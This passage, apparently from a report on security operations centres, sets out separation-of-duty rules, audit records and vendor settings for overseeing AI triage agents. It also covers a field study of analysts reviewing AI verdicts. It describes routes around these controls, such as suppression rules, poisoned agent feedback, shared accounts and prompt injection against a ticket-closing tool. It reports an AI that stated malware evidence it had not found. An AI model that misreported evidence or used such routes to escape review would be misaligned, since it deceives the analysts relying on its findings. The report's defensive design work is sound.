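MMEP stands for "multi-session mutually exclusive privileges". The exclamation mark means that the rule applies to each finding separately, and the 2 means that nobody may use both permissions on the same finding, even in different sessions. The expression does not cover people who configured the AI, because they did so before the finding existed, so a SOC has to track them in another way.

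Simon and Zurko describe a stricter version, "object-based" separation, under which nobody may act on an object they have already acted on. Ana could then run the AI but could not add a note to its finding or reopen the case when she remembered something. The per-finding rule stops her only from recording the verdict.

### Keeping the history

Simon and Zurko picture the history as a three-dimensional table of people, actions and targets. Each cell shows whether that person performed that action on that target. Before accepting Ana's verdict on a finding, the system checks the table to see whether she ran the AI on that finding.

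The entries have to identify people rather than accounts. Many analysts have an everyday account and a second one for administrative work, so Ana could run the AI from one and clear its finding from the other. Simon and Zurko recommend grouping each person's accounts so that the system separates duties between people.

To fill in *C*(*f*), the system needs a record of which version of the instructions produced the finding and who wrote the text in that version. An engineer whose wording is still in use counts as having configured the AI. Once a later version has replaced all her text, she no longer counts as having configured it for new findings.

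Reviewers can also become operators by accident. A reviewer who asks the AI a follow-up question about an alert has run the AI, so a strict system would add her to *R*(*f*) and pass the finding to someone else. The SOC can avoid this by letting reviewers search the logs directly and having them ask an operator for any further AI runs. Exempting follow-up questions would be more convenient but would let a reviewer keep asking until the AI's output matched her view.

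The AI platform usually records who ran the AI, while the ticketing system records the verdict. Chadwick and colleagues faced a similar problem in organisations where no single system had a record of all of a person's roles. They solved it by attaching the identity of the current business process to every access request. In a SOC, both products need to use the same number for each finding and the same identifier for each person. If the ticketing system cannot reach the history, it should leave the verdict open, because otherwise an outage would disable the rule.

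The check also has to run on the server, because greying out a button does not stop someone from sending the same request with a script. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls which documents AI agents may use. Under a similar rule, authors cannot approve their own documents even if they have the reviewer role, and the system enforces this in the interface that both people and programs use. The rule is inactive in the system's ungoverned mode, so an organisation would also need to control who can change the mode.

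### The states of a finding

A finding passes through up to six states between the alert and the end of the case. A person in an extra role, the verifier, checks the recorded verdict before the case closes.

```
new --> recommended --> decided --> verified --> closed
             ^             |           |           |
             |             +-----------+-----------+
             |                         |
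             |                         v
             +--------------------- reopened
```

| Change of state | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| New to recommended | The agent identity, by submitting its finding |
| Recommended to decided | A reviewer who did not configure or run the AI for this finding |
| Decided to verified | A verifier who meets the same condition and did not record the verdict |
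| Verified to closed | The ticketing system, once any response work is complete |
| Decided, verified or closed to reopened | Any operator, reviewer or verifier, or the agent identity if new evidence arrives |
| Reopened to recommended | The agent identity after a new run, or the ticketing system if nobody reruns the AI |

Verifying every verdict would require a third person on every alert. A SOC without enough staff for this can let routine findings go straight from decided to closed, and reserve verification for those where a wrong verdict would do the most damage.

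Permission to reopen cases can be broad because reopening only brings a case back for more scrutiny. Microsoft similarly notes that people can undo everything done by six of its security agents, including changes to an alert's status. But reopening a case cannot recover the days an attacker spent unobserved, so it is a weak substitute for a correct verdict.

Reopening also creates a loophole if the system deletes its history too early. Chadwick and colleagues let a policy specify the first and last steps of a process, so that the system can discard the history after the last step. If a SOC chose closure as the last step, Ana could wait for a colleague to close her finding as malicious, reopen it and then clear it herself, because the system would no longer have a record that she had run the AI. The system needs to keep the history for as long as anyone can reopen the case.

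### Who may do what

The matrix below shows the maximum permissions each role may have. "Audit log" means the record of who ran the AI, who recorded verdicts and who changed permissions. It is separate from the network and login logs that the AI searches for evidence.

| Role | Run AI | Recommend | Record verdict | Verify | Reopen | Change instructions | Read audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
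| Operator | Yes | As a comment | No | No | Yes | With a colleague's approval | Own runs |
| Agent identity | When triggered | Yes | No | No | On new evidence | No | No |
| Reviewer | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Assigned findings |
| Verifier | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Assigned findings |
| Administrator | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Auditor | No | No | No | No | No | No | All |

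Administrators need none of these permissions to create accounts and assign roles. Auditors have read-only access to everything, so they have to ask a reviewer to reopen a case.

One person may hold several of the roles, in which case the per-finding rule determines what they can do with each finding. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that role membership is too coarse for decisions about individual actions, and that permissions should also depend on the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. A reviewer's "yes" might therefore apply only to findings in the recommended state, and exclude alerts about senior executives unless the reviewer has special clearance.

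The agent's row depends on controls outside the AI model. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can call from the effects it has authority to produce. A triage agent connected to a ticketing system may well have a tool for closing tickets. Instructing it never to use that tool gives little protection against prompt injection.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) instead uses ordinary program code to decide whether to authorise each action the model proposes, deny it or hold it for a person's approval. After a denial, the agent may not try to reach the same result through another tool or agent. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, lets an agent grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. This restriction helps a SOC only if no agent starts out with permission to record verdicts.

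### What a verdict record contains

NIST recommends that every audit record establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. A verdict record needs more than this, since someone reading it later has to reconstruct a judgement as well as an event. It should contain:

- the alert, and the number and version of the finding
- the AI's original proposal, including its verdict, proposed action and evidence
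- the model, the version of the instructions and any stored feedback that the AI used
- every run of the AI on the alert, with its result and the person or trigger that started it
- the operator's comments
- the reviewer's verdict, identity and time of decision
- the reviewer's reason and the evidence she relied on
- any bulk action, override or emergency access
- the verifier's decision, and all earlier verdicts if anyone has reopened the case

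The AI's proposed verdict has to stay in the record unchanged. If the software replaces the AI's "benign" with the reviewer's "malicious", nobody can later tell that the reviewer corrected a mistake. The SOC then cannot calculate its catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that reviewers correct.

A useful reason includes a detail that a later reader can check, such as "Employee confirmed by phone at 10:15 that she was on the company VPN". A reason like "agree with AI" only repeats the verdict. Because checkable reasons like the phone confirmation contain personal information, they raise a privacy concern, and NIST advises organisations to consider the privacy risks of what their audit records reveal about individuals.

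The verdict must also refer to one version of the finding. Suppose a reviewer opens version 3 at 10:00, and a scheduled rerun creates version 4 at 10:01 with evidence of a login from another country. If she clicks "benign" at 10:02, the system should alert her that the finding has changed, because otherwise the record will show her clearing evidence she never saw. L3M addresses a similar problem with programs by tying each approval to the exact bytes it covers. A ticketing system could do the same with a cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. Sulpovar and colleagues link the checksums of successive versions in a chain, so that later tampering with an old version can be detected.

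Refused attempts belong in the audit log too. The log in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* contains both the proposed action and the system's decision to authorise it, deny it or hold it for approval. A SOC that logs only successful attempts to record a verdict would not notice an operator who had tried five times to clear her own finding.

### Ways around the rule

Administrators are the hardest people to restrain. An administrator who runs the AI cannot clear its finding just by assigning herself the reviewer role, but she could get around the check by deleting her name from the history, creating a second account or turning the check off. The SOC can require another person to approve changes to roles and to the check itself. NIST's options for protecting the history include storing it on a physically separate system, writing it to media that nobody can overwrite, and requiring two people to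 approve any deletion.

Inherited roles can defeat static separation without anyone intending it. Many organisations arrange roles in a hierarchy, so that a senior role includes the permissions of the junior roles. A SOC manager placed above both operators and reviewers then has both sets of permissions, even though no administrator assigned her either role. Ferraiolo and colleagues deal with this by applying the separation rules to inherited roles as well as assigned ones. Static separation also fails if a single role contains every permission needed for the task, because the rules only restrict combinations of roles.

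Li and colleagues proved that checking whether a set of role exclusions achieves the intended separation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The SOC can check the operator rule more simply by listing all the permissions each person receives by any route and looking for anyone who can both run the AI and record verdicts. The per-finding rule is less vulnerable to inheritance because it depends on what a person did, whatever role allowed them to do it.

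Shared accounts undermine the per-finding rule. If everyone on the night shift logs in as "soc-night", the history cannot show which of them ran the AI. The system must then either bar the whole shift from clearing the finding or let anyone on it do so, including the person who ran the AI. Where a SOC cannot avoid a shared account, NIST suggests adding the individual user's identity to the audit record. The simplest protection is to give shared accounts no permission to record verdicts.

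An agent that acts under a person's account creates two problems. The setup steps in Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* have the user assign an existing account to agents from partner companies. Suppose Ben is a reviewer and Ana runs an agent that uses his account. The agent can record a verdict because Ben's account has permission to. The history may also name Ben as the person who ran the AI, which leaves Ana free to clear the finding from her own run. If a product does not support agent identities, the SOC can create a separate account for the agent, without verdict permission. It can also require reviewers to confirm each verdict with a fresh login that an agent cannot complete.

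Bulk closure lets an analyst close 200 findings with one click. If the system checks only whether she may use the bulk function, it will let her close findings she produced herself, so it has to check her permission for each finding. Copying one reason into 200 tickets also leaves little record of why each was closed. Bulk closure is easier to justify for repeated alerts with a single cause, such as a faulty backup program that triggers the same detection rule every minute.

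Suppression rules go further, because they keep alerts from reaching the queue. An operator who is not allowed to clear the São Paulo finding could write a rule that hides all future alerts from that network address. Those alerts would produce no findings, so no verdict check would run, and the effect would be the same as clearing them in advance. NIST counts filtering rules and intrusion-detection settings among the security functions that need explicit authorisation. A SOC that follows the operator rule should require a second person to approve each suppression rule. It should also give each rule an expiry date and keep the hidden alerts where an auditor can find them.

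Feedback to the AI can have a similar effect and is even less visible. Microsoft gives the example of an analyst who tells a phishing agent that emails from hrtools.com come from the company's training vendor, and that it should not flag them unless the link leads to malware. The agent stores this comment and applies it to later emails. If an attacker takes over the vendor's email and links to a fake login page, the page can steal passwords without containing any malware. The agent may then propose a benign verdict on every email in the attack because of one reasonable comment.

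Microsoft lets administrators decide who may give feedback, and lets them view, edit and delete what the agent has stored. But the agent does not explain how it interprets a comment, and the screen does not warn users when two comments conflict. Microsoft's general setup guidance allows the same group of users to run an agent, give it feedback and manage its memory.

Under the per-finding rule, people whose feedback shaped a finding have helped to configure the AI and belong in *C*(*f*). Applied strictly, this could disqualify a whole team, because good reviewers are the most likely to correct the AI. If the product records which feedback the AI used for a finding, a SOC can count only that feedback. Otherwise, reviewers can submit corrections as suggestions, which the engineers who maintain the instructions can adopt or reject.

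### Emergency access

As with containment, an operator alone on duty can restore a blocked system and leave the verdict to a colleague if the SOC separates permission to lift a block from permission to clear a finding.

Some systems do not allow this, for example because they keep a computer isolated until someone closes its ticket. The SOC then needs an emergency role that lets the operator record a verdict on her own finding. Using the role should require a written reason and immediately notify a manager. The verdict should stay in the decided state until a verifier checks it, even if the SOC normally lets similar findings close without verification.

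Emergency access also needs to end automatically. NIST provides for systems to disable emergency accounts after a fixed period, so that removal does not depend on an administrator finding time. The system should also end any open sessions, because in some products a person who loses a role keeps access to a file until they next try to open it. If analysts use the emergency role several times a week, the SOC probably has a staffing problem.

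### Substitute controls for small teams

Per-finding separation needs fewer people than static separation because analysts can swap roles from one alert to the next. Two analysts on different shifts can clear each other's findings at handover. A small team can run short of people if the SOC also counts configuring the AI as involvement in a finding and requires a separate person to verify each verdict. In a team of three, if one person wrote the AI's instructions and another ran it, only one is left to record the verdict and nobody can verify it.

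Some small organisations let one person hold more than one role. Simon and Zurko mention a commercial security device that kept the manager who chose the authorising officers separate from the officers, although its documentation suggested that small companies could combine the two roles. Combining them lets work continue but gives up the separation. Delayed review by an outside party preserves more of the separation.

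Under delayed review, the operator records a provisional verdict on her own finding, and someone outside the team, such as a reviewer from a security provider, a sister company or an audit firm, checks it later. NIST allows another organisation to review audit records when the organisation that owns them cannot, and a SOC can apply the same idea to verdicts. The per-finding rule then bars the operator from verifying the verdict on her own finding, rather than from recording it.

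Outside review catches mistakes only after the event, so its value depends on the delay. If the reviewer checks cases weekly, a false closure will wait three and a half days on average, and up to seven, before anyone has a chance to notice it. With daily review, the average falls to half a day. The SOC also has to keep its evidence for longer than the delay, because once the login logs have expired, the reviewer can check only the AI's summary.

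An outside reviewer needs access to the original evidence and the list of AI runs, and permission to reopen a case. The system should choose which cases she sees, since an operator who selected them could leave out the doubtful ones. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it to someone else, so sharing the evidence requires a separate decision. The reviewer must also have had no part in configuring the AI, which rules out the consultant who wrote its instructions.

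## How Splunk, Microsoft and GitHub divide these permissions

Splunk, Microsoft and GitHub all let an organisation restrict who may close an alert. None documents a setting that requires different people to work on and approve the same finding, so a person with the right role can approve their own work in all three. They differ in how much they separate permissions by role and in what they let an AI do on its own.

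### Resolved and Closed in Splunk

Splunk Enterprise Security, a SIEM, uses "finding" for what most products call an alert, whether or not an AI has examined it. An alert starts as New, moves to In Progress or Pending, then becomes Resolved and finally Closed. According to Splunk's *Change the status of a finding or an investigation*, Resolved means the alert's owner has dealt with the cause and is waiting for verification, and Closed means someone has verified the resolution.

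Splunk keeps the verdict in the disposition field, separate from the alert's status. According to Splunk, analysts can mark an alert as a false positive without changing its status, so the alert can remain open. Restricting who may close alerts does not by itself restrict who may record verdicts, so a SOC has to check the permissions for both fields.

To restrict closure in Splunk, an administrator opens each status in the settings and chooses which roles may move an alert from that status to each other status. A person can change an alert's status only if their role has permission to make the change and the current status allows a move to the new one. Neither condition depends on who made the previous change.

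Splunk's documentation is inconsistent about whether analysts can close alerts by default. The settings guide lists five statuses that analysts can choose, not including Closed. But in an example in the same guide, administrators remove the analysts' permission to move alerts to Closed, which would be unnecessary if analysts didn't have it. Splunk also describes the analyst role as able to "perform all transitions", and according to its instructions for an older version, analysts could make any status change to an investigation by default. It is safest to assume that analysts can close alerts until an administrator removes that permission. A SOC can check in a minute by trying to close a test alert from an analyst's account.

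The guide's first example controls the order in which analysts change an alert's status, but it does not separate duties. The administrator removes permissions until an analyst can move an alert only from New to In Progress or Pending, then to Resolved, then to Closed. The same analyst can still mark an alert Resolved and then Closed, but cannot reopen it after realising that closing it was a mistake.

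To require someone else to take the last step, the administrator also has to remove the analysts' permission to move alerts from Resolved to Closed and give it to a verifier role. This separates duties only by role, so a person who holds both roles can still take both steps.

The guide's second example shows how to stop analysts from moving a New alert straight to Resolved or Closed, which Splunk presents as giving administrators control over how alerts are closed. The steps change only the permissions on New, so an analyst may still be able to move the alert to In Progress and resolve it from there unless the administrator changes the other statuses too.

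Administrators can also weaken the verification step without changing the analysts' permissions. If they turn off the Resolved status, a finished alert goes directly to Closed, and "Closed" no longer implies a separate check. If they add closing statuses, such as "False Positive", each one needs its own restrictions. Suppression rules can also weaken verification. According to Splunk's list of roles, even the basic user role can manage these rules, although Splunk intends that role for security directors who only read dashboards. Splunk's table of capabilities marks only one role as able to edit them by default, so this also needs checking on the installed version.

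### Splunk administrators who verify their own work

Splunk's *Notable event statuses*, the manual for version 3.0, required "another party (admin)" to verify an alert before it could move from Resolved to Closed. The current definition of Closed still mentions verification but no longer specifies who must do it.

Suppose an administrator investigates an alert, marks it Resolved and then wants to close it. The platform's administrator role inherits all of Enterprise Security's permissions, including the analysts'. But one sentence in the settings guide limits status changes to people who hold the analyst or administrator role directly, not just by inheritance. If the software works that way, she can assign herself the analyst role. If that role cannot close alerts, she can edit the status settings to allow it. Neither of Splunk's two conditions requires the person who closes an alert to be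 someone other than the person who resolved it.

An administrator can therefore verify her own work. Version 3.0 probably did not prevent this either, because the old manual's "another party" was an instruction about workflow, and the settings it described were also based on role.

Recent versions make the rule easier to audit. Version 8.7, released in September 2026, added a searchable history of analysts' changes, according to Splunk's release notes. An auditor could use it to find alerts that the same person resolved and closed. Version 8.8 followed in October in controlled availability, and Splunk says its new templates help administrators create custom roles that don't inherit permissions from existing ones. But Splunk warns that users can sometimes reach core resources outside Enterprise Security's control, which can leave gaps in the audit trail. It advises giving access only to trusted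 people.

It may be harder to find out why an alert was closed. In version 7.3, administrators could require analysts to enter a comment of a minimum length when updating an alert. According to the release notes for version 8.8, this is no longer possible in version 8, although Splunk's instructions for changing a status still refer to a setting that makes notes compulsory.

Splunk reopens some closed groups automatically. If new alerts join a closed group within a set time, Splunk returns the group to New and adds a note explaining why.

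### Splunk's AI analyst

Splunk's AI SOC analyst investigates new alerts and proposes one of four dispositions: true positive, false positive, benign positive or needs review. It stores its proposal separately and does not overwrite the analyst's disposition, which preserves the record needed to calculate a catch rate.

Splunk states that the agent "never changes any fields on your behalf" and that the analyst controls the final disposition. The same page describes one setting that lets the agent close alerts it identifies as benign positives and another that lets it open investigations for true positives. The release notes for version 8.7 also describe the agent carrying out permitted actions automatically. Splunk's statement is therefore true only if the administrator has left these permissions off.

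If the agent's closures use the ordinary Closed status, the queue will show alerts as verified when no person has looked at them. Splunk's setup instructions don't specify which status the agent applies, or whether the restrictions on the analyst role also apply to the agent.

Analysts need only access to the investigation and to the connected tools that the agent runs. Splunk suggests that they use the agent's recommendations to close false and benign positives quickly. The agent usually starts automatically, so the analyst who closes an alert may not have run it. The people who choose the agent's permitted actions, data sources and written guidance for each type of detection have the most influence over the result. Version 8.6 required a dedicated permission for AI settings, according to Splunk's *Turn on or turn off the Triage agent*, which lets an organisation keep that work away from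 analysts.

The agent examines about 200 alerts a day for each customer, and only the first ten when one detection produces more than ten at once. In a large SOC, people or other software will still have to make the first assessment of many alerts.

### What Microsoft's triage agent may record

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent has more authority by design. It needs permission to read security data and, for reported emails, the messages themselves. It also needs the "Alerts (manage)" permission to change an alert's classification and status.

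The agent resolves false alarms and also records a verdict on the incidents it leaves open for analysts. It assigns each alert to itself, tags the incident and enters "True Positive" before anyone opens the incident, so the proposal and the recorded verdict are the same entry.

Anyone with permission to manage alerts can overturn either verdict by selecting a new classification. Microsoft describes no verification step between the agent's verdict and the resolution of a false positive. Analysts can filter the queue by the agent's tag to find its work, and each alert includes an explanation and a diagram of the agent's steps, but no one is required to review the agent's work.

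Tuning rules, like suppression rules, can be used to bypass review. The agent does not receive alerts that a tuning rule has already resolved, so Microsoft tells customers to disable such rules for any alerts they want triaged.

### A dedicated identity or an existing account

During setup, Microsoft offers two kinds of account for the agent and recommends creating a new agent identity in Entra. The setup screen then lists only roles that include the permissions the agent needs, or creates a suitable role.

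Customers can instead connect an existing user account, and the agent then inherits all of that account's permissions. Microsoft advises customers who do this to create a separate account for the agent, with minimal permissions and a recognisable name.

A user account also brings practical problems. The agent stops when the account's authentication expires, so Microsoft suggests a distant expiry date. The account cannot use Privileged Identity Management, Microsoft's system for granting powerful permissions only for short periods, because that system doesn't support long-running background work. The account therefore permanently holds permission to close alerts, and the organisation has to watch it for misuse.

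### Supervisors with the agent's own permissions

Microsoft tells customers to give the people who monitor the agent at least the same permissions as the agent. These supervisors need to open the reported email to check whether the agent read it correctly, and they need to manage alerts to reverse a mistake.

The drawback is that every supervisor can also close alerts. Even viewing the agent's results requires permissions at least equal to the agent's, so an auditor who only needs to read them would also be able to change alerts. An organisation that wants read-only auditors may instead be able to use Microsoft's Purview audit logs, which record the agent's decisions and reasoning.

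### Who can teach the agent, and who can undo the lesson

Analysts can teach the agent by correcting it, currently only on email and collaboration alerts. An analyst who disagrees with a verdict changes the classification and writes a reason. Microsoft stores this feedback for auditing, but it affects later verdicts only if the analyst chooses to use it for teaching. If so, the agent turns the comment into a lesson, which the analyst can preview before saving. The agent also checks whether the lesson is relevant to the email and whether it conflicts with an earlier one. These safeguards are better than those described in Microsoft's general guidance on agent feedback.

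Anyone with the same permissions as the agent can overturn a verdict, write the lesson, approve the preview and save it without a second person. If Ana wrongly clears a phishing email and saves a lesson that its sender is legitimate, her mistake carries over to similar emails.

Only someone with Entra's Security Administrator role can reject a saved lesson. If Ben notices Ana's mistake, he can correct the classification of the next email, but he can't remove her lesson. He may not be able to save a correct lesson either, because the agent won't save one that conflicts with hers. He can reword his lesson to avoid the conflict or ask an administrator to reject hers.

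Setting up, pausing or removing the agent and managing its identity also require the Security Administrator role. Microsoft does not state a reason for these restrictions. Setup is probably restricted because it gives software lasting access to company data and the power to close alerts. Microsoft may restrict rejecting a lesson because doing so can change the verdict on many future emails. But saving a lesson can change just as many verdicts, and an ordinary analyst can do that, so the restriction does more to prevent careless removal of good lessons than to keep bad ones out.

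Microsoft's arrangement combines several duties that a SOC might want to separate. The agent proposes a verdict, records it and closes the alert if it classifies the alert as harmless. The analyst reviews the verdict and can also change how the agent decides later ones. The Security Administrator chooses the agent's permissions and controls which lessons the agent keeps, and Microsoft documents no rule against that person also reviewing alerts.

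The agent starts automatically, so no analyst counts as having run it on a particular alert. Per-finding separation would instead bar the administrator who configured it, and any analysts whose lessons it used, from reviewing the alert. The feedback page lists who wrote each lesson, but Microsoft describes no setting that uses those names to restrict who may review an alert.

### Dismissal requests on GitHub

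GitHub, a service where developers store and share code, has a feature that comes closer to a two-person rule. GitHub's alerts flag weaknesses in software rather than attacks in progress, so a developer usually has more time to deal with them than an analyst has with a suspicious login. Secret scanning finds passwords and keys left in code, code scanning finds programming flaws, and Dependabot finds outside components with known vulnerabilities. Dismissing one of these alerts corresponds to clearing an alert in a SOC.

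Developers can normally dismiss alerts themselves. GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal* describes an optional setting that requires people with write access to the code to request approval instead. An organisation owner or security manager then approves the request, which dismisses the alert, or denies it, which leaves the alert open. The feature first covered code scanning and secret scanning. In December 2025, GitHub announced its extension to Dependabot in *You can now require reviews before closing Dependabot alerts*.

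Every requester has to give a reason, although the form varies. At launch, GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal for code scanning and secret scanning* required a written comment explaining each request. For Dependabot, GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Dependabot alert dismissal requests* requires anyone requesting a dismissal through the API to choose one of five reasons, such as that the alert is inaccurate, the risk is tolerable or nobody has time to fix the problem. A comment is optional, so a developer can submit "tolerable risk" with no explanation. The reviewer must write a message with the decision, though it can be as short as "Used in tests."

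A problem left unfixed for lack of time may still be harmful, so a SOC that copied this list would need to record such problems separately from harmless ones. Otherwise, its records would mix real attacks that nobody investigated with false alarms.

According to GitHub's *Enabling delegated alert dismissal for secret scanning*, requests to dismiss secret-scanning alerts expire after a week, and the developer then has to submit a new one. The alert stays open in the meantime, so a missing reviewer causes delay rather than a false closure. GitHub warns that the process can cause friction and recommends having enough security managers to review requests regularly.

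Organisation owners and security managers are exempt from the rule and can dismiss alerts without a request or anyone else's approval. An organisation can create a custom role for other approvers, but the permissions GitHub lists for that role also include direct dismissal. GitHub doesn't document whether approvers can approve their own requests, but this makes little practical difference because they can dismiss alerts without one.

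Repository administrators can switch the feature on for their own code. To stop them from switching it off, an organisation owner has to apply it through an enforced configuration, which locks the setting.

GitHub lets an organisation install apps that review and approve requests automatically, for example to apply a fixed policy or connect an outside security tool. If that tool used an AI model, the AI could approve a developer's request without anyone else looking at it. An organisation that wants human approval has to withhold the permission to approve requests from its apps.

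With that restriction, the design would suit an AI that only makes recommendations. A program needs only permission to read Dependabot alerts to submit a dismissal request. An AI agent could submit its finding as a request under its own identity, and a person would have to approve it before the alert closed. With Microsoft's agent, the alert closes first, and a person may or may not reverse the closure.

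### Defra's approval process

*Resolving GitHub security alerts*, from the UK government's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, requires the department's developers to get approval before they dismiss an alert or bypass push protection. Push protection blocks developers from uploading code that appears to contain a password or key.

A developer dismisses the alert with a reason, which creates a request, and then posts a link and a brief explanation in a Slack support channel. The approvers may accept the request immediately or ask for more information, and they reply in the same channel. Defra expects the owners of each repository to review their alerts regularly, so the initial work stays with them rather than moving to a central team.

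A chat channel makes a request less likely to expire unnoticed, but some of the reasoning may then exist only in the chat, where an auditor reading GitHub's log would not see it. The guide does not specify what approvers must check or who approves an approver's own request. It is evidence that a large organisation operates such a rule, but it gives no figures on how many requests approvers refuse, so whether the rule catches mistakes is unknown.

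### Google, CrowdStrike and ServiceNow

Other vendors leave more of the decision to the customer's automation. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a Triage and Investigation Agent that classifies alerts as true or false positives and explains its assessment. According to Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, the agent also gives a confidence score, and customers can use the results to control later steps in a playbook, an automated sequence of actions. A customer could write a playbook that closes every alert the agent classifies as a false positive with high confidence. The playbook's author would then have decided the outcome of thousands of alerts in advance, without recording a verdict on any of them.

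Google keeps analysts in control of "critical, high-impact actions", according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. The important question for a SOC is whether closing an alert counts as high-impact. Google Cloud's *Permissions for the Chronicle API* lists the agent's permissions in a separate group, which should help a customer give different roles to the people who run the agent and the people who close alerts.

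CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI also classifies each new alert from a computer or server and recommends an action. CrowdStrike says customers decide whether to escalate or close alerts, using their own criteria and playbooks, and that the AI takes no automated response actions by default. Customers can require human approval for an action or let it run automatically. CrowdStrike offers role-based permissions and audit logs for agents that customers build. Requiring human approval satisfies the operator rule only if the system also checks that the approver did not build or run the agent.

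ServiceNow, which sells ticketing software, provides an agent that writes closing notes for security incidents. *Security incident wrap up generator AI agent* lists the agent's role as analyst and includes a tool for closing an incident as a false positive. If the SOC has reserved closure for analysts, the agent's role still allows it to close incidents. The agent has no automatic trigger by default, but administrators can add one.

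### Comparison of the three main products

Splunk allows separation by role, GitHub builds it into its request process, and Microsoft applies it mainly to managing the agent. None of the three companies documents a check that compares the person recording or verifying a verdict with everyone who helped produce it, but their records can reveal a violation afterwards. In GitHub, for example, an auditor can filter requests by requester and by reviewer, but has to search separately for direct dismissals, which involve no request.

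| | Splunk Enterprise Security | Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent | GitHub delegated dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a verdict | The AI or an analyst | The agent, which records it at the same time | Anyone with write access to the code |
| Who records it | Analysts; the AI can close benign positives if an administrator allows it | The agent | Owners, security managers, custom approvers and authorised apps |
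| Who verifies it | Any role that may move an alert from Resolved to Closed | No required step | The approver of a request; nobody for a direct dismissal |
| Who reverses it | Any role that may move an alert out of Closed | Anyone who may manage alerts | Anyone with permission to reopen alerts |
| Who changes the AI's later behaviour | People who control the AI settings | Analysts with the agent's permissions can teach it; Security Administrators set it up and reject lessons | Not applicable |
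| Separation by role | Optional | For setup and rejecting lessons | Yes, but approvers can dismiss alerts directly |
| Separation by person and finding | None documented | None documented | None documented |

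## What analysts did with AI verdicts in working centres

Splunk, Microsoft and GitHub all allow one person to both produce a finding and approve it. The fullest record of what analysts do in that position comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a field study by researchers at the University of South Florida. They compared the verdict an AI proposed with the verdict the analyst filed on 108 real tickets. The analyst who filed the verdict had also run the AI, so the study shows human review without separation of duties and cannot show whether a second person would have done better.

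### A university SOC and its AI companion

The 14-month fieldwork took place in the SOC of a large university, where 10 to 20 student analysts worked alongside two full-time analysts and two managers. Two doctoral students joined as tier-1 analysts and worked regular shifts. They built an AI system, the Companion, around the procedure they had learned. They tried it on their own tickets before offering it to colleagues for the last four months.

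An analyst started the Companion by giving it a ticket number. The Companion checked the outside address in the alert against threat-intelligence services, then searched the SIEM for the internal computer that had contacted it. It identified which device was using that internal address at the time and who owned it, then drafted a report with its evidence, a verdict and a recommended action. Its tools could only read data, so it could not close a ticket or block an account. For most of the period it ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on a single machine inside the SOC.

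The 108 tickets date from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Six analysts worked on them, but three supplied 100. The SOC's managers gave access to the AI only to more experienced analysts, all with at least six months in the job, to reduce the chance that wrong information would go unnoticed. Analysts used the AI voluntarily and chose which tickets to run through it.

Some analysts also wrote instructions for the Companion, so on 55 tickets the person judging the finding had shaped how the AI produced it. Analysts reused more of the draft on these tickets, with a median text similarity of 98.2%, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. The researchers take this as a sign that the Companion fitted the analysts' work better. But the analysts who wrote their own instructions may already have been the keenest users, and a draft that follows an analyst's own habits is less likely to challenge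 them.

Analysts restarted 14 tickets from the beginning, nine of them under different instructions. The study reports how much of the draft survived on these tickets. That measure does not show whether anyone reran the AI to get a more convenient verdict.

### Content, verdict and recommended action

Two researchers coded what happened to each draft. Analysts used some or all of the Companion's text on 98 tickets (91%), agreed with its verdict on 72 (67%) and kept its recommended action on 74 (69%).

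Analysts seldom edited a draft heavily. On 59 tickets the filed report was at least 95% similar to the draft, and on 28 it was less than 75% similar. Even a report written from scratch is still about 50% similar to the draft, because it names the same addresses and computers. Most analysts seem to have decided early whether a draft was usable, then either pasted nearly all of it or started again.

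On 34 tickets, the analyst removed the Companion's proposed action and recommended doing nothing, usually while keeping the evidence and analysis. In two of these cases, the action was unnecessary because someone had already disabled the account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic. The researchers found no ticket on which an analyst added an action or made one stronger.

The overall rates combine two very different results. When the Companion proposed a benign verdict, analysts accepted both its verdict and its recommendation every time. On the other 70 tickets, they kept 34 of its verdicts and 36 of its recommendations, about half of each.

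### The verdicts compared

The study's counts give this comparison of what the Companion proposed and what analysts filed:

| The Companion's verdict | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to something less serious. They closed 26 uncertain findings as benign, downgraded eight malicious ones and raised two uncertain ones to malicious.

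One detection rule accounts for 15 of the 26 uncertain findings that analysts closed as benign. It detects tunnels made with a Cloudflare service that lets people on the internet reach a computer inside a private network. According to the alert text, a known hacking group has used such tunnels to control infected machines. But students run their own devices on a university network, and it is normal for them to set up a tunnel for a project. The analysts knew this, but none of the Companion's tools could have provided that information.

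The researchers attribute these cases to local knowledge that the AI lacked, which is probably right for most of them. But knowing that students often create tunnels does not establish that a student created this one. An attacker who chose the same service would benefit from the same reasoning, so the analyst would still need to find out who owned the device and what it was doing.

On seven tickets, the Companion proposed a malicious verdict and the analyst filed a benign one. The researchers consider only one of these a clear mistake by the Companion. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some password-stealing programs use such sites, so the alert included a link to a sample of one such program as background. The Companion reported the sample as though it had been found on the computer, although its own search had turned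 up no matching activity there.

The researchers describe the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much a clean reputation for the outside address should count against a match with a malicious pattern. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the incoming traffic. The Companion called the traffic malicious because it looked like an attack, while the analyst called it benign because it had not got through. They were judging different things, and a SOC with a separate category for failed attacks would have recorded fewer disagreements.

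### Why the comparison cannot reveal false closures

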